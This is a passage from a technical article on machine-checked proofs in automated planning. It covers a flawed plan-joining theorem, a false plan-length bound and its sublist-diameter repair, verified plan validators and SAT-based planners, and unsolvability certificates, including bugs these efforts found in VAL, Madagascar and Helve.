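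Both conditions became important when the 2019 theorem dropped the requirement that the quotient come from symmetries. Suppose someone handwrites a quotient in which a van carries one parcel from a source to a destination and drives back. One instantiation, for deliveries, uses the depot as the source and the house as the destination. Another, for returns, swaps them. Each is one-to-one, but *van at source* in one and *van at destination* in the other are the same real variable. After a delivery the van is back at the depot, but the plan for a return starts by loading a parcel at the house. The condition on pairs rules out this combination.

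### Why thousands of benchmarks did not reveal the fault

According to Abdulaziz and colleagues, the bad scenario never occurred in the thousands of standard benchmark problems in their earlier experiments. They attribute this to luck, because the planner they used never produced a plan with a spurious action.

Luck probably had little to do with the experiments missing the fault. That planner was LAMA, which searches forward from the initial state and at each state considers only the actions whose preconditions hold. This matches the usual definition of planning. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) defines the next state only for actions that are applicable in the current one, and *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) requires each action in a solution to be applicable in the state the previous action produces. Under either definition,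 make *p*₃, refill, fire, arm is not a plan. A planner that follows these definitions cannot return it, so the experiments could not have exposed the fault, however many benchmarks were run. There were also fewer relevant trials than "thousands" suggests, because only a joined plan can go wrong in this way and the method had produced one for just 439 problems.

The fault therefore arises only under the rule that inapplicable actions do nothing. The researchers say this rule made their proofs smoother and their theorems more general. But it also meant that their theorem covered plans LAMA could not return, and all the false cases were among those plans. Under the usual definition of a plan, the assumption missing from the joining lemma would have held automatically.

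That makes the practical danger small for anyone who pairs the method with a conventional planner, but Abdulaziz and colleagues argue that the danger will grow. Robotics planners often have to allow for actions that may have no effect. The researchers expect such actions to become more common in classical planning too, as systems learn models of the world that sacrifice some accuracy for simplicity.

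Conditional effects in PDDL, which occur only if some further condition holds, can cause the same failure. For example, an action might arm the system and, if the system is already armed, also fire it. A conventional planner could correctly use this action once in the quotient plan, but the second copy would fire the system. Rem-cless would not help, because the action has no precondition that could fail. The HOL4 model has no conditional effects, so this is not a counterexample to the verified theorem, but anyone extending the method to such actions would have to solve the problem again.

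### Would random testing have found it?

Given the right problem, a tester who fed the method plans with idle actions would have had a good chance of finding the fault. The quotient of the seven-variable example has four actions and so 4^4 = 256 sequences of length four. Under the do-nothing rule, 24 of them solve the augmented quotient. Six of the 24 contain a fire that does nothing, and all six fail when copied and joined. The other 18 work. A program that tried sequences at random would find one of the six failing plans almost at once.

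Choosing the problem is harder. In the delivery problem, each copy returns the van to the depot, so every shared variable has its initial value again when the next copy starts. An action that was idle in the first copy is then idle in all the others, and no number of random plans would produce a failure. The same is true of Gripper, where each copy brings the robot back with its gripper empty. A failure requires a shared variable that one copy changes and does not restore, an action that was idle only because of that variable's old value, and an effect that does harm. Randomly generating small problems could plausibly produce this combination, since seven variables and five actions are enough. But the tester would first have to suspect that idle actions matter, and Abdulaziz and colleagues did not suspect this before they attempted the proof.

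Abdulaziz and Lammich's verified validator would have caught the bad plan with less work, even if no one had suspected an error. It requires every action to be executable, so it would have rejected the eight-step plan at its third action. It would not have shown that the theorem was wrong, however, and it would also reject plans whose idle actions are harmless.

All of this comes from one team's account of its own algorithm, and the team presents the bug as an argument for formal verification. But anyone can check the counterexample by working through its eight steps by hand. A single case can't show how often published planning algorithms contain such errors. Abdulaziz and colleagues suspect that the field is especially prone to them, because its combinatorial arguments and dense notation make corner cases easy to miss. They had already found mistakes in their own and other people's work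 while formalising bounds on plan length.

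## A false theorem about plan length and its repair

One of those earlier mistakes was in a formula for the greatest length a shortest plan can have. A SAT-based planner searches only for plans of up to *N* steps, so it needs this bound before it can conclude that no plan exists. If *N* is too small, the planner can miss a plan and falsely report that none exists, and if *N* is too large, the search becomes impractically long.

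The simplest safe bound on plan length comes from counting states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, because cutting the steps between the two visits would make it shorter. With *n* true-or-false variables, it therefore has at most 2^*n* − 1 steps. The bound is 31 steps for delivering one parcel and about 4.6 × 10^18 for delivering twenty. No formula that uses only *n* can give a lower bound that is still safe, because some problems can only be solved by counting in binary through all 2^*n* states.

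In *Computing Upper Bounds on Lengths of Transition Sequences* (2013), Rintanen and Gretton proposed splitting the variables into groups to get much smaller bounds on plan length. They used this method to settle a planetary rover problem that had been open since a 2006 competition. The planner had to show that no plan achieved a certain set of goals. The hardest such set had eleven goals and a bound of 3,486 steps, and a search that long takes days. For four of those goals the bound was 730 steps, and the planner proved within hours that no plan could achieve even those four together.

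### Splitting the variables by dependency

A variable *v* depends on a variable *u* if some action has *u* in its precondition and *v* in its effect, or changes both. The dependency graph has an arrow from *u* to *v* whenever *v* depends on *u*. In the delivery problem, the load action requires the van to be at the depot and changes the parcel's location, so the parcel's variables depend on the van's. The van's variables do not depend on the parcel's, because neither drive action involves the parcel.

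Projection onto a group of variables deletes all other variables and drops any action left with no effect. The projection onto the parcel's three variables keeps the load and unload actions, without their conditions on the van. The projection onto the van's two variables keeps only the two drive actions.

The parcel's part never needs more than two actions, and the van's part never more than one. Two parcel actions leave three gaps for driving: before, between and after them. One drive in each gap makes at most 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 steps in total. This bound is exact, since a van that starts at the house and must finish at the depot needs five: drive back, load, drive out, unload, drive back. In general, if the dependent part needs at most *a* steps and the other part at most *b*, the same reasoning gives

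*a* + (*a* + 1)*b* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1.

Rintanen and Gretton illustrate it with one package, an aeroplane and three trucks. The package needs at most nine loading and unloading actions, with at most five vehicle movements before each, so 54 steps are enough.

### Three floors with a bound of one step

The reasoning is sound for the delivery problem, but whether it holds in general depends on what "needs at most *a* steps" means. Rintanen and Gretton took it to mean the length of the longest shortest plan from the initial state to any other state. This is close to the diameter, a standard measure for graphs. The diameter is the length of the longest shortest action sequence from any state to any other state reachable from it.

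A year later, in *Mechanising Theoretical Upper Bounds in Planning*, Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish tried to reproduce the result in HOL4 and found two faults in it. Gretton was correcting his own paper. The first fault, which was easy to fix, was that the definition required a shortest plan to every state, including unreachable ones such as a parcel in two places at once, for which no plan exists. The second was that the inequality was false even after this fix. Their workshop paper prints it under the heading "Not-A-Theorem 1".

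*Verified Over-Approximation of the Diameter of Propositionally Factored Transition Systems* (Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish, 2015) gives a small counterexample with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and seven actions. One can think of it as a lift in a building with floors 0 to 3. The variables *x* and *y* encode the floor: both are false for floor 0, only *x* is true for floor 1, only *y* is true for floor 2, and both are true for floor 3. The variable *z* locks the express buttons.

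| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | floor 0 | floor 1 |
| *b* | floor 1 | floor 2 |
| *c* | floor 2 | floor 3 |
| four express actions | *z* false | floor 3, 2, 1 or 0 |

The floor depends on *z*, and *z* depends on nothing else, so the variables split into {*z*} and {*x*, *y*}. No action changes *z*, so the projection onto *z* has diameter 0. In the projection onto *x* and *y*, the express actions lose their only precondition, so every floor is one action away and the diameter is 1. The formula then gives a bound of (1 + 1)(0 + 1) − 1 = 1 step.

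But if *z* is true, the express actions never work, and getting from floor 0 to floor 3 takes three steps (*a*, *b*, *c*). A planner that used the bound would search for plans of at most one step, find none, and wrongly report that the lift cannot reach floor 3.

The 2013 proof sketch started from a plan for the dependent part and inserted actions from the other part between its steps. It assumed that a shortest plan for the dependent part could always be extended to a full plan this way. Here the shortest plan is a single express action, and inserting actions cannot make it work because no action unlocks the buttons.

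A formula that gives larger bounds would also fail. In a building with 2^*k* floors and an express action for each, the climb takes 2^*k* − 1 steps while the two projections still have diameters 0 and 1, so no function of those two numbers can bound its length for every *k*. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (Abdulaziz and Berger, 2021) cites a general proof that the diameters of projections cannot bound the diameter of the whole system.

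The 2014 paper used a different counterexample, in which the longest shortest plan has seven steps. It gives the values 1 and 6 for the two parts, but the formula would then allow 13 steps and the example would not contradict it. The 1 is apparently a slip, since that part is a single variable that no action changes, so its value is 0. With 0 and 6, the formula allows only six steps.

### The algorithm that escaped

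Abdulaziz and colleagues presume that the 2013 algorithm and its experimental results are correct, because the program used state counts for the individual parts instead of the faulty quantity. In the lift example, the four floors allow three steps and the two values of *z* allow one, so the formula gives (3 + 1)(1 + 1) − 1 = 7, which is above three.

To get smaller bounds, Rintanen and Gretton left some arrows out of the dependency graph. When an action changes two variables, they draw an arrow from one to the other only if some actions make the first variable true and others make it false. On one rover problem, this lowered the bound from 235 steps to 122. The HOL4 definition of dependency keeps all such arrows, so the machine-checked theorems do not cover this reduction.

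The false theorem would have misled anyone who tried to improve the program by replacing state counts with diameters, which are often much smaller. Experiments would probably not have revealed the error. *Formally Verified Algorithms for Upper-Bounding State Space Diameters* reports that bounds computed from diameters were valid on every one of thousands of benchmark problems.

### Shortening a plan only by deleting steps

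Hardware researchers already had a safe alternative. In 2002, Baumgartner, Kuehlmann and Abraham showed that one can combine the recurrence diameters of a circuit's parts. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. For the lift's floors it is 3, because the lift can visit all four without returning to any, and the formula then correctly gives 3. But recurrence diameters are hard to compute and can be exponentially larger than diameters.

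Abdulaziz and colleagues introduced a quantity between the two, the sublist diameter, written ℓ. Take any starting state and any sequence of actions. Delete as many actions as possible, without adding or reordering any, so that the remaining sequence still ends in the same state. The sublist diameter is the greatest length that can remain after this shortening. For the diameter, by contrast, one may replace the sequence with a completely different one. The researchers proved in HOL4 that for every system *P* with finitely many actions, where *d* is the diameter and rd the recurrence diameter,

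*d*(*P*) ≤ ℓ(*P*) ≤ rd(*P*).

In the projection onto the floors, the sequence *a*, *b*, *c* takes the lift from floor 0 to floor 3, and deleting any of its actions changes where the lift ends up. The sublist diameter is therefore 3, although a single express action would also take the lift from floor 0 to floor 3.

Now suppose the only actions are the four express actions, and they have no preconditions. The recurrence diameter is still 3, but the sublist diameter is 1, because the last action in any sequence determines the final floor and the rest can be deleted. Adding *a*, *b* and *c* back allows no new moves but raises the sublist diameter to 3. Unlike the other two measures, the sublist diameter depends on how the actions are written, not just on which moves are possible.

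With this quantity the theorem holds. Suppose that the variables of *P* fall into two disjoint sets, the parents and the children, and that no parent depends on a child. Let *P*₁ be the projection onto the parents and *P*₂ the projection onto the children. Then

ℓ(*P*) < (ℓ(*P*₁) + 1)(ℓ(*P*₂) + 1).

Since the diameter is at most ℓ(*P*), a planner can safely use the right-hand side, minus one, as its *N*.

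### The stitching proof

The proof takes an arbitrary action sequence and constructs a sublist that reaches the same state and satisfies the bound. Abdulaziz and colleagues illustrate the construction with a system in which *w* and *x* are the parents and *v*, *y* and *z* are the children.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | none | *x* true |
| *b* | *x* true | *y* true |
| *c* | *x* true | *v* false |
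| *d* | *x* true | *w* true |
| *e* | *y* true | *v* true |
| *f* | *w* and *y* true | *z* true |
| *g* | *x* false | *y* and *z* true |

At the start, *v* is true and the other four variables are false. The sequence *a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *d*, *e*, *f* makes all five true, but it sets *x* and *w* twice and makes *v* false only to make it true again. The construction removes this waste in stages.

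| Stage | Sequence |
|---|---|
| original | *a*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *d*, *e*, *f* |
| projected onto the children | *b*, *c*, *e*, *f* |
| shortened by deletion | *b*, *f* |
| stitched back into the original | *a*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *d*, *f* |
| each run of parent actions shortened | *a*, *b*, *d*, *f* |

Stitching goes through the original sequence, keeping every parent action and only the child actions that the shortening kept. The result still works because parent actions have no preconditions on children, so deleting child actions does not affect them. Whenever a remaining child action runs, the parents have the same values as in the original run, and the children have the values that the shortened sequence gives them. In the example, *w* is still true when *f* runs because both copies of *d* remain.

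The shortest sequences used to define the diameter come with no such guarantee. They may contain actions not in the original run, such as an express action in the lift, and the parents may never have the values these actions require.

The bound follows by counting. At most ℓ(*P*₂) child actions remain, so there are at most ℓ(*P*₂) + 1 runs of parent actions before, between and after them. Each run shrinks to at most ℓ(*P*₁) actions. In the example system, ℓ is 2 for the parents and 3 for the children, so every sequence can be shortened to at most 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 steps.

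The HOL4 proof of the stitching lemma takes 1,300 lines, including comments. Like the lemma about joining copied plans, the stitching lemma assumes that the sequences contain no idle steps.

Papers that present a machine-checked proof can still contain errors. The 2014 and 2015 papers define stitching in a way that, applied literally to this example, also removes the parent actions and leaves only *b*, *f*. The 2015 definition of the recurrence diameter counts the states on a path instead of the steps, which gives 4 for a system whose recurrence diameter the same paper lists as 3. The later journal article gives both definitions correctly. Proving the theorem about the three measures in HOL4 could not have exposed the second error, because ℓ(*P*) ≤ rd(*P*) remains true if rd is one too large.

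### Tighter bounds

Most problems have more than two groups of variables. With twenty parcels there are 21 groups, one for the van and one for each parcel. The 2013 method works from the bottom up. For each group that no other group depends on, it computes a bound that covers the group and everything it depends on, then adds these bounds together. If the goal also fixes the van's final position, each parcel contributes five steps and the total is 100, which counts the van again for every parcel.

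Abdulaziz and colleagues proved a formula that works from the top down. For each group *V*, with projection *P*_V, it computes

N(*V*) = ℓ(*P*_V) × (1 + the sum of N(*C*) over all groups *C* that depend directly on *V*),

and the sum of N(*V*) over all groups is a bound for the whole problem. Each parcel now contributes 2, and the van contributes 1 × (1 + 40) = 41, for a total of 81 steps. A single trip takes 41, so there is still some slack, but far less than with the state count. The researchers compared the two methods on 1,030 competition problems and found that the older one gave looser bounds because of its repeated counting.

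The top-down formula does not help when all the variables depend on one another. *A State-Space Acyclicity Property for Exponentially Tighter Plan Length Bounds* (Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish, 2017) therefore uses a different structure, in which some variables never return to a value they have left. For example, a parcel goes from the depot to the van to the house and never back. Fixing the parcel's position and removing all actions that contradict it leaves a smaller problem, called a snapshot, which can be bounded separately. In each of the three snapshots only the van can move, so each needs at most one step. Adding the two steps that move the parcel between positions gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5, the same bound as before.

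The gain is much larger in the main test case, a protocol for hotel keys. Reception gives each new guest the next key in a series for the room, and the door stops accepting the old key once someone enters with the new one. The goal is to check whether a guest can ever enter a room that now belongs to someone else. Rooms are independent of one another, so their bounds are added together. Within a room all the variables depend on one another, but the key that opens the door only moves forward through the series. Fixing that key and the last key issued removes the circular dependency, so the top-down formula applies again.

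A hybrid algorithm alternates between the two kinds of splitting until it can split no further. On 1,000 versions of the hotel problem, its bound never exceeded 990 steps, while the top-down formula alone gave a bound below a million for only 285 of them. With the hybrid bounds as *N*, the SAT-based planner Madagascar proved 635 versions safe, while Aidos, which had won a competition for detecting unsolvable problems, proved 285 safe. Madagascar also proved 53 competition problems unsolvable, including 27 that Aidos could not, and found plans for 162 problems that it had not solved with its usual search strategy, though 150 of these came from a single domain, about lifts.

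The snapshot formula is valid even with ordinary diameters, but the hybrid is not, because it also uses the top-down formula. The hybrid's HOL4 proof therefore uses the sublist diameter throughout. To write the proof, the researchers also had to state the exact condition for the algorithm to terminate, which is that each split produces strictly smaller problems. The theorem assumes that two other routines correctly find the dependencies and the forward-moving variables, and it does not cover Madagascar, so the 635 safety results also depend on unverified software.

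All these programs used state counts for the smallest parts, because computing sublist diameters exactly is NP-hard. Abdulaziz and Berger later used recurrence diameters instead, which the inequality ℓ ≤ rd justifies. Many of their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller, but in the worst case the computation takes time doubly exponential in the size of the part.

### The HOL4 library and its Isabelle port

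The proofs about plan length grew into a library of about 14,000 lines on factored transition systems. About 10,000 of those lines were for the top-down algorithm. The snapshot and hybrid algorithms needed only about 2,000 each because most of the background theory was already in place. The library also includes about 1,000 lines on instantiations, the renamings that the quotient planner uses to copy its plans.

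Abdulaziz and colleagues generalised much of this theory beyond true-or-false variables. For instance, the theorems about executing and projecting action sequences also cover variables with infinitely many possible values, such as whole numbers or positions along a road. The researchers hope that others will use these theorems for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change.

The length bounds do not cover actions that compute new values from old ones, which the researchers leave to future work. The bounds assume finitely many actions and, in the HOL4 development, true-or-false variables, which guarantee that a longest shortest path exists. Actions can only set variables to fixed values, so "add one to the odometer" would need a separate action for every reading. With infinitely many readings, there would be no longest shortest path to bound.

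In October 2018, Kurz and Abdulaziz published an Isabelle/HOL port of the snapshot algorithm's proof and the part of the library it needs. Their verified SAT-based planner is also in Isabelle/HOL, so a bound on plan length proved there could extend the planner's findings that no plan exists to plans of every length.

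## Verified checkers and planners used to test unverified ones

The verified SAT-based planner is also useful for testing other planners. Abdulaziz and Kurz ran it alongside Madagascar, the planner from the plan-length experiments, and found problems for which Madagascar wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed. This kind of test needs only two programs that should give the same answers. If they disagree, either one of them has a bug or they implement different interpretations of the planning language. The machine-checked proof makes a bug in the verified planner much less likely.

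### Three validators on the same plans

A fault in a plan validator is especially awkward because people use validators to catch other programs' mistakes. Most planning competitions use VAL, a C++ program whose many optimisations make it hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp and kept it close to the definition, which makes it slower. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich compared both with a validator they had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL (*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*).

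The verified validator handles STRIPS problems with types, constants and action costs, and it allows "not", "or" and equality in preconditions. This is enough for the vast majority of competition problems, but the validator does not support axioms (rules that derive some facts from others) or actions with durations.

To build their validator, Abdulaziz and Lammich first defined a valid plan in ordinary mathematical terms, such as sets, which took 50 lines. By their rough count, the corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL. They then wrote a fast program that uses search trees in place of sets, and proved that it reports success exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. Readers can therefore learn what the program checks from the short definition. The proof does not cover the parser or the command-line code. To guard against mistakes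 in the definition, Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved properties that any sensible definition should have, such as that a well-typed plan never leads to a state that mentions undeclared objects.

The test plans came from the planner Fast Downward and covered 27 competition domains. The table gives each validator's total and its longest running time in two of the domains.

| Validator | Plans accepted | Slowest Logistics plan | Slowest Visitall plan |
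|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 1,263 | 0.048 s | 0.528 s |
| INVAL | 1,374 | 0.360 s | 50.992 s |
| verified validator | 1,373 | 0.024 s | 1.304 s |

The validator is unusually fast for a verified program. For comparison, Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than Spin. They made their validator fast by repeatedly measuring where it spent its time, then changing both the code and its proof.

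INVAL accepted one more plan than the verified validator because one problem file declares a type with an empty list of objects. The grammar that Abdulaziz and Lammich followed requires at least one object there, so neither program made an error in checking the plan.

VAL's total is missing 111 plans, the same as the number of crashes the researchers report. The missing plans all fall in seven domains, and four of these are missing exactly twenty plans each. This pattern suggests that a few features of the problem files caused all the crashes, so there may not be many separate faults.

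Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL can also accept incorrect plans, though not on the competition problems. This is more serious than a crash, which is easy to notice. For example, if an action requires the fact (P OA OB) and the state contains (P O AOB) instead, VAL treats the two as the same fact. It probably compares the names without a separator, so both pairs become OAOB. They used this to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepts. They also found that VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan if one of its actions has no precondition, and that INVAL runs forever on domains with circular type declarations if its type checker is on.

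Abdulaziz and Lammich cite the competition benchmarks' failure to reveal these bugs as an argument for formal verification. But the benchmark run was a weak test of whether validators wrongly accept invalid plans. The plans all came from an established planner and were presumably almost all valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have looked perfect. Deleting an action from each plan would have given the validators some plans to reject. Even that would probably have missed the confusion of names, which arises only when object names collide.

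### Plans that carry their own proofs

A user can also ask for a proof along with each plan. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, did this in Agda, where a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type. They treat a plan as a function whose type states which facts hold before and after the plan runs. A script translates a PDDL problem and its plan into Agda and writes the proof. Agda rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Checking took 29 seconds for a Logistics plan of 24 actions and 42 seconds for an Mprime plan of 11. The Logistics proof applies 887 rules, and 838 of these only record that an action leaves some fact unchanged, so Hill and colleagues attribute the slowness to their script rather than the method. Agda can also compile a checked plan into an executable program, and their three compiled examples each ran in 0.02 seconds.

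The work also exposed an ambiguity in PDDL. In the Logistics domain, nothing prevents a plan from moving a car from the museum to the museum. This action both removes and adds the fact that the car is at the museum. According to Hill and colleagues, the PDDL specification does not define which of these happens first, so some planners conclude that the car is still there and others that it is not. Their own system rejects the plan as inconsistent. Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition removes facts before adding new ones, so the move is legal and the car stays at the museum. The two machine-checked tools would therefore give opposite results on this plan, although each is correct by its own definition.

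### Actions that take time

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the verified validator to the part of PDDL 2.1 in which actions have durations. Such an action can have separate preconditions and effects at its start and end, and an invariant that must hold while it runs. For example, unloading a parcel might take five minutes and require the van to stay at the house throughout. A plan gives each action a starting time and a duration, and actions may overlap.

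Maria Fox and Derek Long defined valid plans of this kind in 2003 by describing a procedure for checking them. The procedure lists every moment when an action starts or ends, then replaces each action with instantaneous pieces: its start, its end, and a test of its invariant halfway between each pair of neighbouring moments.

Abdulaziz and Koller found that a fully detailed formal version of this procedure became complicated and unreadable. Their own definition instead requires a sequence of states that starts from the initial state, changes only when actions start or end, and finishes in a goal state. Every start and end must have its precondition satisfied, simultaneous starts and ends must not interfere, and the invariants of running actions must hold. They proved this definition equivalent to one built from instantaneous pieces, in which the invariant tests may fall anywhere between neighbouring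 moments, so the choice of the halfway point was arbitrary.

Abdulaziz and Koller were also able to drop a parameter. Fox and Long require a fixed minimum gap, called epsilon, between actions that interfere, and VAL takes epsilon as an input. Suppose the van has to be at the depot when loading ends at minute 5, and it drives off at minute 5.001. VAL rejects this plan if the user sets epsilon to 0.01. Abdulaziz and Koller require only that the gap be greater than zero. Fox and Long had argued that any check of numerical conditions, including time, needs some tolerance, but the verified validator doesn't need one because it computes with exact fractions. Under the new definition, a user who wants a more realistic gap than a thousandth of a minute has to build it into the problem.

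The verified validator and VAL agreed on every tested plan that two temporal planners produced for the 2014 competition domains. The verified validator was consistently slower but never took more than a second. As in the 2018 test, the plans came from working planners, so the agreement shows little about how VAL handles wrong plans.

### From a planning problem to a formula

A validator needs a plan to check, so it cannot check a planner's report that no plan exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz's planner can confirm such a report for plans of limited length. It translates the planning problem into a propositional formula through a chain of intermediate forms, and the researchers verified each translation separately, as developers of verified compilers do.

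| Form | The delivery problem in this form |
|---|---|
| output file of Fast Downward's translator | numbered variables with numbered values, and named actions |
| finite-domain representation | the van is at the depot or the house; the parcel is at the depot, in the van or at the house |
| STRIPS | the five true-or-false variables |
| propositional formula | a copy of each variable for every point in time, and of each action for every step |
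| DIMACS, the input format of SAT solvers | lists of integers |

Published descriptions of planners usually leave out the file formats. Abdulaziz and Kurz included them because users would otherwise have to trust the programs that convert between the files and the mathematics. These conversions involve little mathematics, but the researchers found them very easy to define incorrectly. They discovered while writing the proof that the first translation is correct only for actions without conditional effects.

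This development also handles failed preconditions differently. In the finite-domain representation, execution stops at the first action whose preconditions fail and ignores the rest of the sequence. The sequence unload, load, drive out, unload therefore does nothing here, although it delivers the parcel under the HOL4 rule. Before returning a plan, the planner removes actions that cannot execute, much as the repaired quotient planner does.

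For a limit of *h* steps, called the horizon, the formula combines these conditions:

- At time 0 all variables have their initial values, and at time *h* the goal holds.
- If an action occurs in step *t*, its precondition holds at time *t* and its effect at time *t* + 1.
- If a variable changes during a step, some action in that step has this change as its effect.
- Two actions that interfere never occur in the same step.

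Two actions interfere if one sets to false a variable that the other needs to be true. For the delivery problem at *h* = 3, the formula has twenty variables for the states and twelve for the actions.

The last condition is needed because the formula allows several actions in one step. Without it, load and drive out could both occur in the first step, since the van is at the depot when the step begins. Unload could follow in the second, so the formula would be satisfiable at *h* = 2. The planner would then have to order load and drive out, and if it put drive out first, the van would leave without the parcel. Load needs *van at depot*, which drive out makes false, so the condition forbids the pair. Actions that do not interfere with each other can run in any order.

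Letting actions share steps makes the formulas much smaller in practice. With twenty parcels, all the loading fits into the first step and all the unloading into the third, so the formula has a satisfying assignment at *h* = 3. The planner extracts a plan of 41 actions from that assignment.

The soundness and completeness theorems therefore measure length differently. The valid plan that soundness guarantees may contain more than *h* actions, but completeness covers only plans of at most *h* actions.

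Kissat, an unverified program, searches for an assignment. If it finds one, the verified planner checks it against the formula before extracting a plan. If it finds none, it outputs a proof that none exists, and a separate verified program by Lammich checks that proof. Both kinds of answer are therefore guaranteed for the given horizon. The guarantee applies to Fast Downward's translation of the PDDL files, and the translation itself is unverified. Three years earlier, Eriksson and Helmert had described certifying that such an unsatisfiable formula rules out short plans as an open problem, and Abdulaziz and Kurz present their own proof as a solution.

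### The plans that Madagascar missed

Abdulaziz and Kurz used both their own program and Madagascar to generate formulas for competition problems at horizons of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and at a computed upper bound on plan length. They then ran Kissat on them. They limited encoding and solving together to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

For at least 24 problems from variants of the Rovers and PARCPrinter domains, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula even though a plan existed within the horizon. This happened because incorrect constraints on which actions exclude each other ruled out valid plans in which several actions share a step.

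For example, a planner may have to deliver two parcels that can both be loaded in the first step and unloaded in the third. If it wrongly forbids the two load actions from sharing a step, its formula at *h* = 3 has no satisfying assignment, and it reports that there is no plan of that length. At *h* = 4 it finds a plan that loads the parcels one after the other.

Constraints that were wrong only about which actions can share a step would still allow any plan that executes one action at a time, so the planner would find a plan once the horizon reached the number of actions in such a plan. The fault would slow the planner and produce plans with more steps than necessary, but it could not make a solvable problem look unsolvable at a horizon that bounds the number of actions. Madagascar's results on the hotel keys used such horizons, so this fault alone gives no reason to doubt them.

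Finding the fault also did not require the proof. Any other planner that found a plan within the horizon would have contradicted Madagascar, and executing that plan would have shown which planner was correct. A verified planner is more valuable when another planner reports that a plan of some length exists but does not output it, or when two unverified planners both report that none exists.

The count of 24 problems does not give a fault rate. The test could reveal a missed plan only if Kissat solved a satisfiable formula from the verified program, and that program often ran out of memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any output. Kissat solved 4,015 satisfiable formulas from the verified program and 6,103 from Madagascar. Nearly three quarters of the 4,015 came from a single domain. None came from Openstacks, Tidybot or Barman, so the test could not have revealed a missed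 plan in those domains. Madagascar also ran without its usual search for facts that hold in every reachable state.

It is even harder to generalise to other tools. VAL, INVAL and Madagascar are well known, but they are only three programs, and a few causes may account for all their failures. The comparison of temporal validators found no disagreement. These experiments show that widely used planning tools contained faults, some of which ordinary benchmark runs had missed, but not how common such faults are.

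When the verified program did produce a formula, Kissat usually solved it faster than Madagascar's. This was unexpected, because the verified program's formula grows with the square of the number of actions, while Madagascar's grows linearly. Madagascar keeps its formula short by adding auxiliary variables, and Abdulaziz and Kurz suspect that these slow the solver down, though they have not tested this. Madagascar was still faster overall when the time to generate the formula was included.

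### Certificates that no plan exists

A SAT-based planner examines one horizon at a time, but the certificates that Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced in 2017 rule out plans of every length in classical planning. Temporal problems need other methods. Nicodemus (2026) explains these certificates and develops a verified checker for them in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*.

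The simplest certificate is a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. If such a set exists, no sequence of actions can reach the goal.

If roadworks remove the drive out action from the delivery problem with twenty parcels, no action leads out of the set of states in which neither the van nor parcel 1 is at the house. The van cannot reach the house without drive out, and unloading a parcel there requires the van to be there. The set contains the initial state but no goal state, because the goal requires parcel 1 to be at the house. A one-line description of the set covers 2^60 of the 2^62 combinations of values, and a checker can verify these properties without listing the combinations.

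Every unsolvable problem has a certificate of this form, because the set of all reachable states always qualifies. But when that set has no regular structure, its description may be little shorter than a list of its states, which can be exponentially long.

A better format would probably not solve this in general because, as Abdulaziz and Kurz point out, NP would equal PSPACE if every unsolvable problem had a short, quickly checkable certificate. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have such certificates.

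The format affects which problems have short certificates. A set can be given as a decision diagram, one of two restricted kinds of logical formula, or an explicit list. Each format makes some operations fast and others slow, and different search methods need different formats. A planner that combines several methods may therefore have no single format for expressing the whole set.

In 2018, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed a second kind of certificate that avoids this problem. It is a proof, built from small steps, that certain states are dead, meaning that no plan passes through them. One rule, for example, is that a set of states is dead if every action from the set leads back into it or into states already known to be dead, and any goal states in the set are also known to be dead. The proof is complete when it establishes that the initial state is dead, or that all goal states are.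 The checker verifies most steps by matching them to the form of a rule, and has to compute something only for a few basic facts, such as that one set of states is contained in another.

Nicodemus wrote a checker for these proofs in Lean 4 and proved that if it accepts a certificate, the problem has no plan. At the thesis defence in January 2026, the code for the set formats was still missing, so the checker could not process real certificates or be run alongside Helve, Eriksson's C++ checker for the same certificates.

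Even so, work on the thesis uncovered a critical bug in Helve. One kind of basic fact is that a set of actions *A* is contained in another set *B*. Because of a wrong variable name, Helve loaded *B* twice and compared it with itself, so this check always succeeded. Helve would therefore accept a certificate's claim that the set of all actions is contained in the empty set.

With this false claim, one could derive that even the ordinary delivery problem, which has a plan of three actions, is unsolvable. With no actions available, nothing leads out of the initial state. By the false claim, the same holds for the full set of actions. If the initial state is not a goal state, the rules then allow the conclusion that it is dead and the problem unsolvable. Helve rejects the simplest version of this derivation because of an unrelated restriction on the form of basic facts, but Nicodemus notes that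 a modified version works for specific problems. Nicodemus also thinks that unexpected results would probably have revealed the bug fairly quickly.

Formalising the theory also exposed a smaller error. The formal definition of a dead state in Eriksson's doctoral thesis leaves out the first state of a plan. Taken literally, it would make the initial state of a solvable problem dead if the plan never returned to it. Through the formalisation, Nicodemus also found that checking two kinds of basic fact requires one fewer operation on the set formats than the original theory assumed.

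### Solvers for uncertain outcomes

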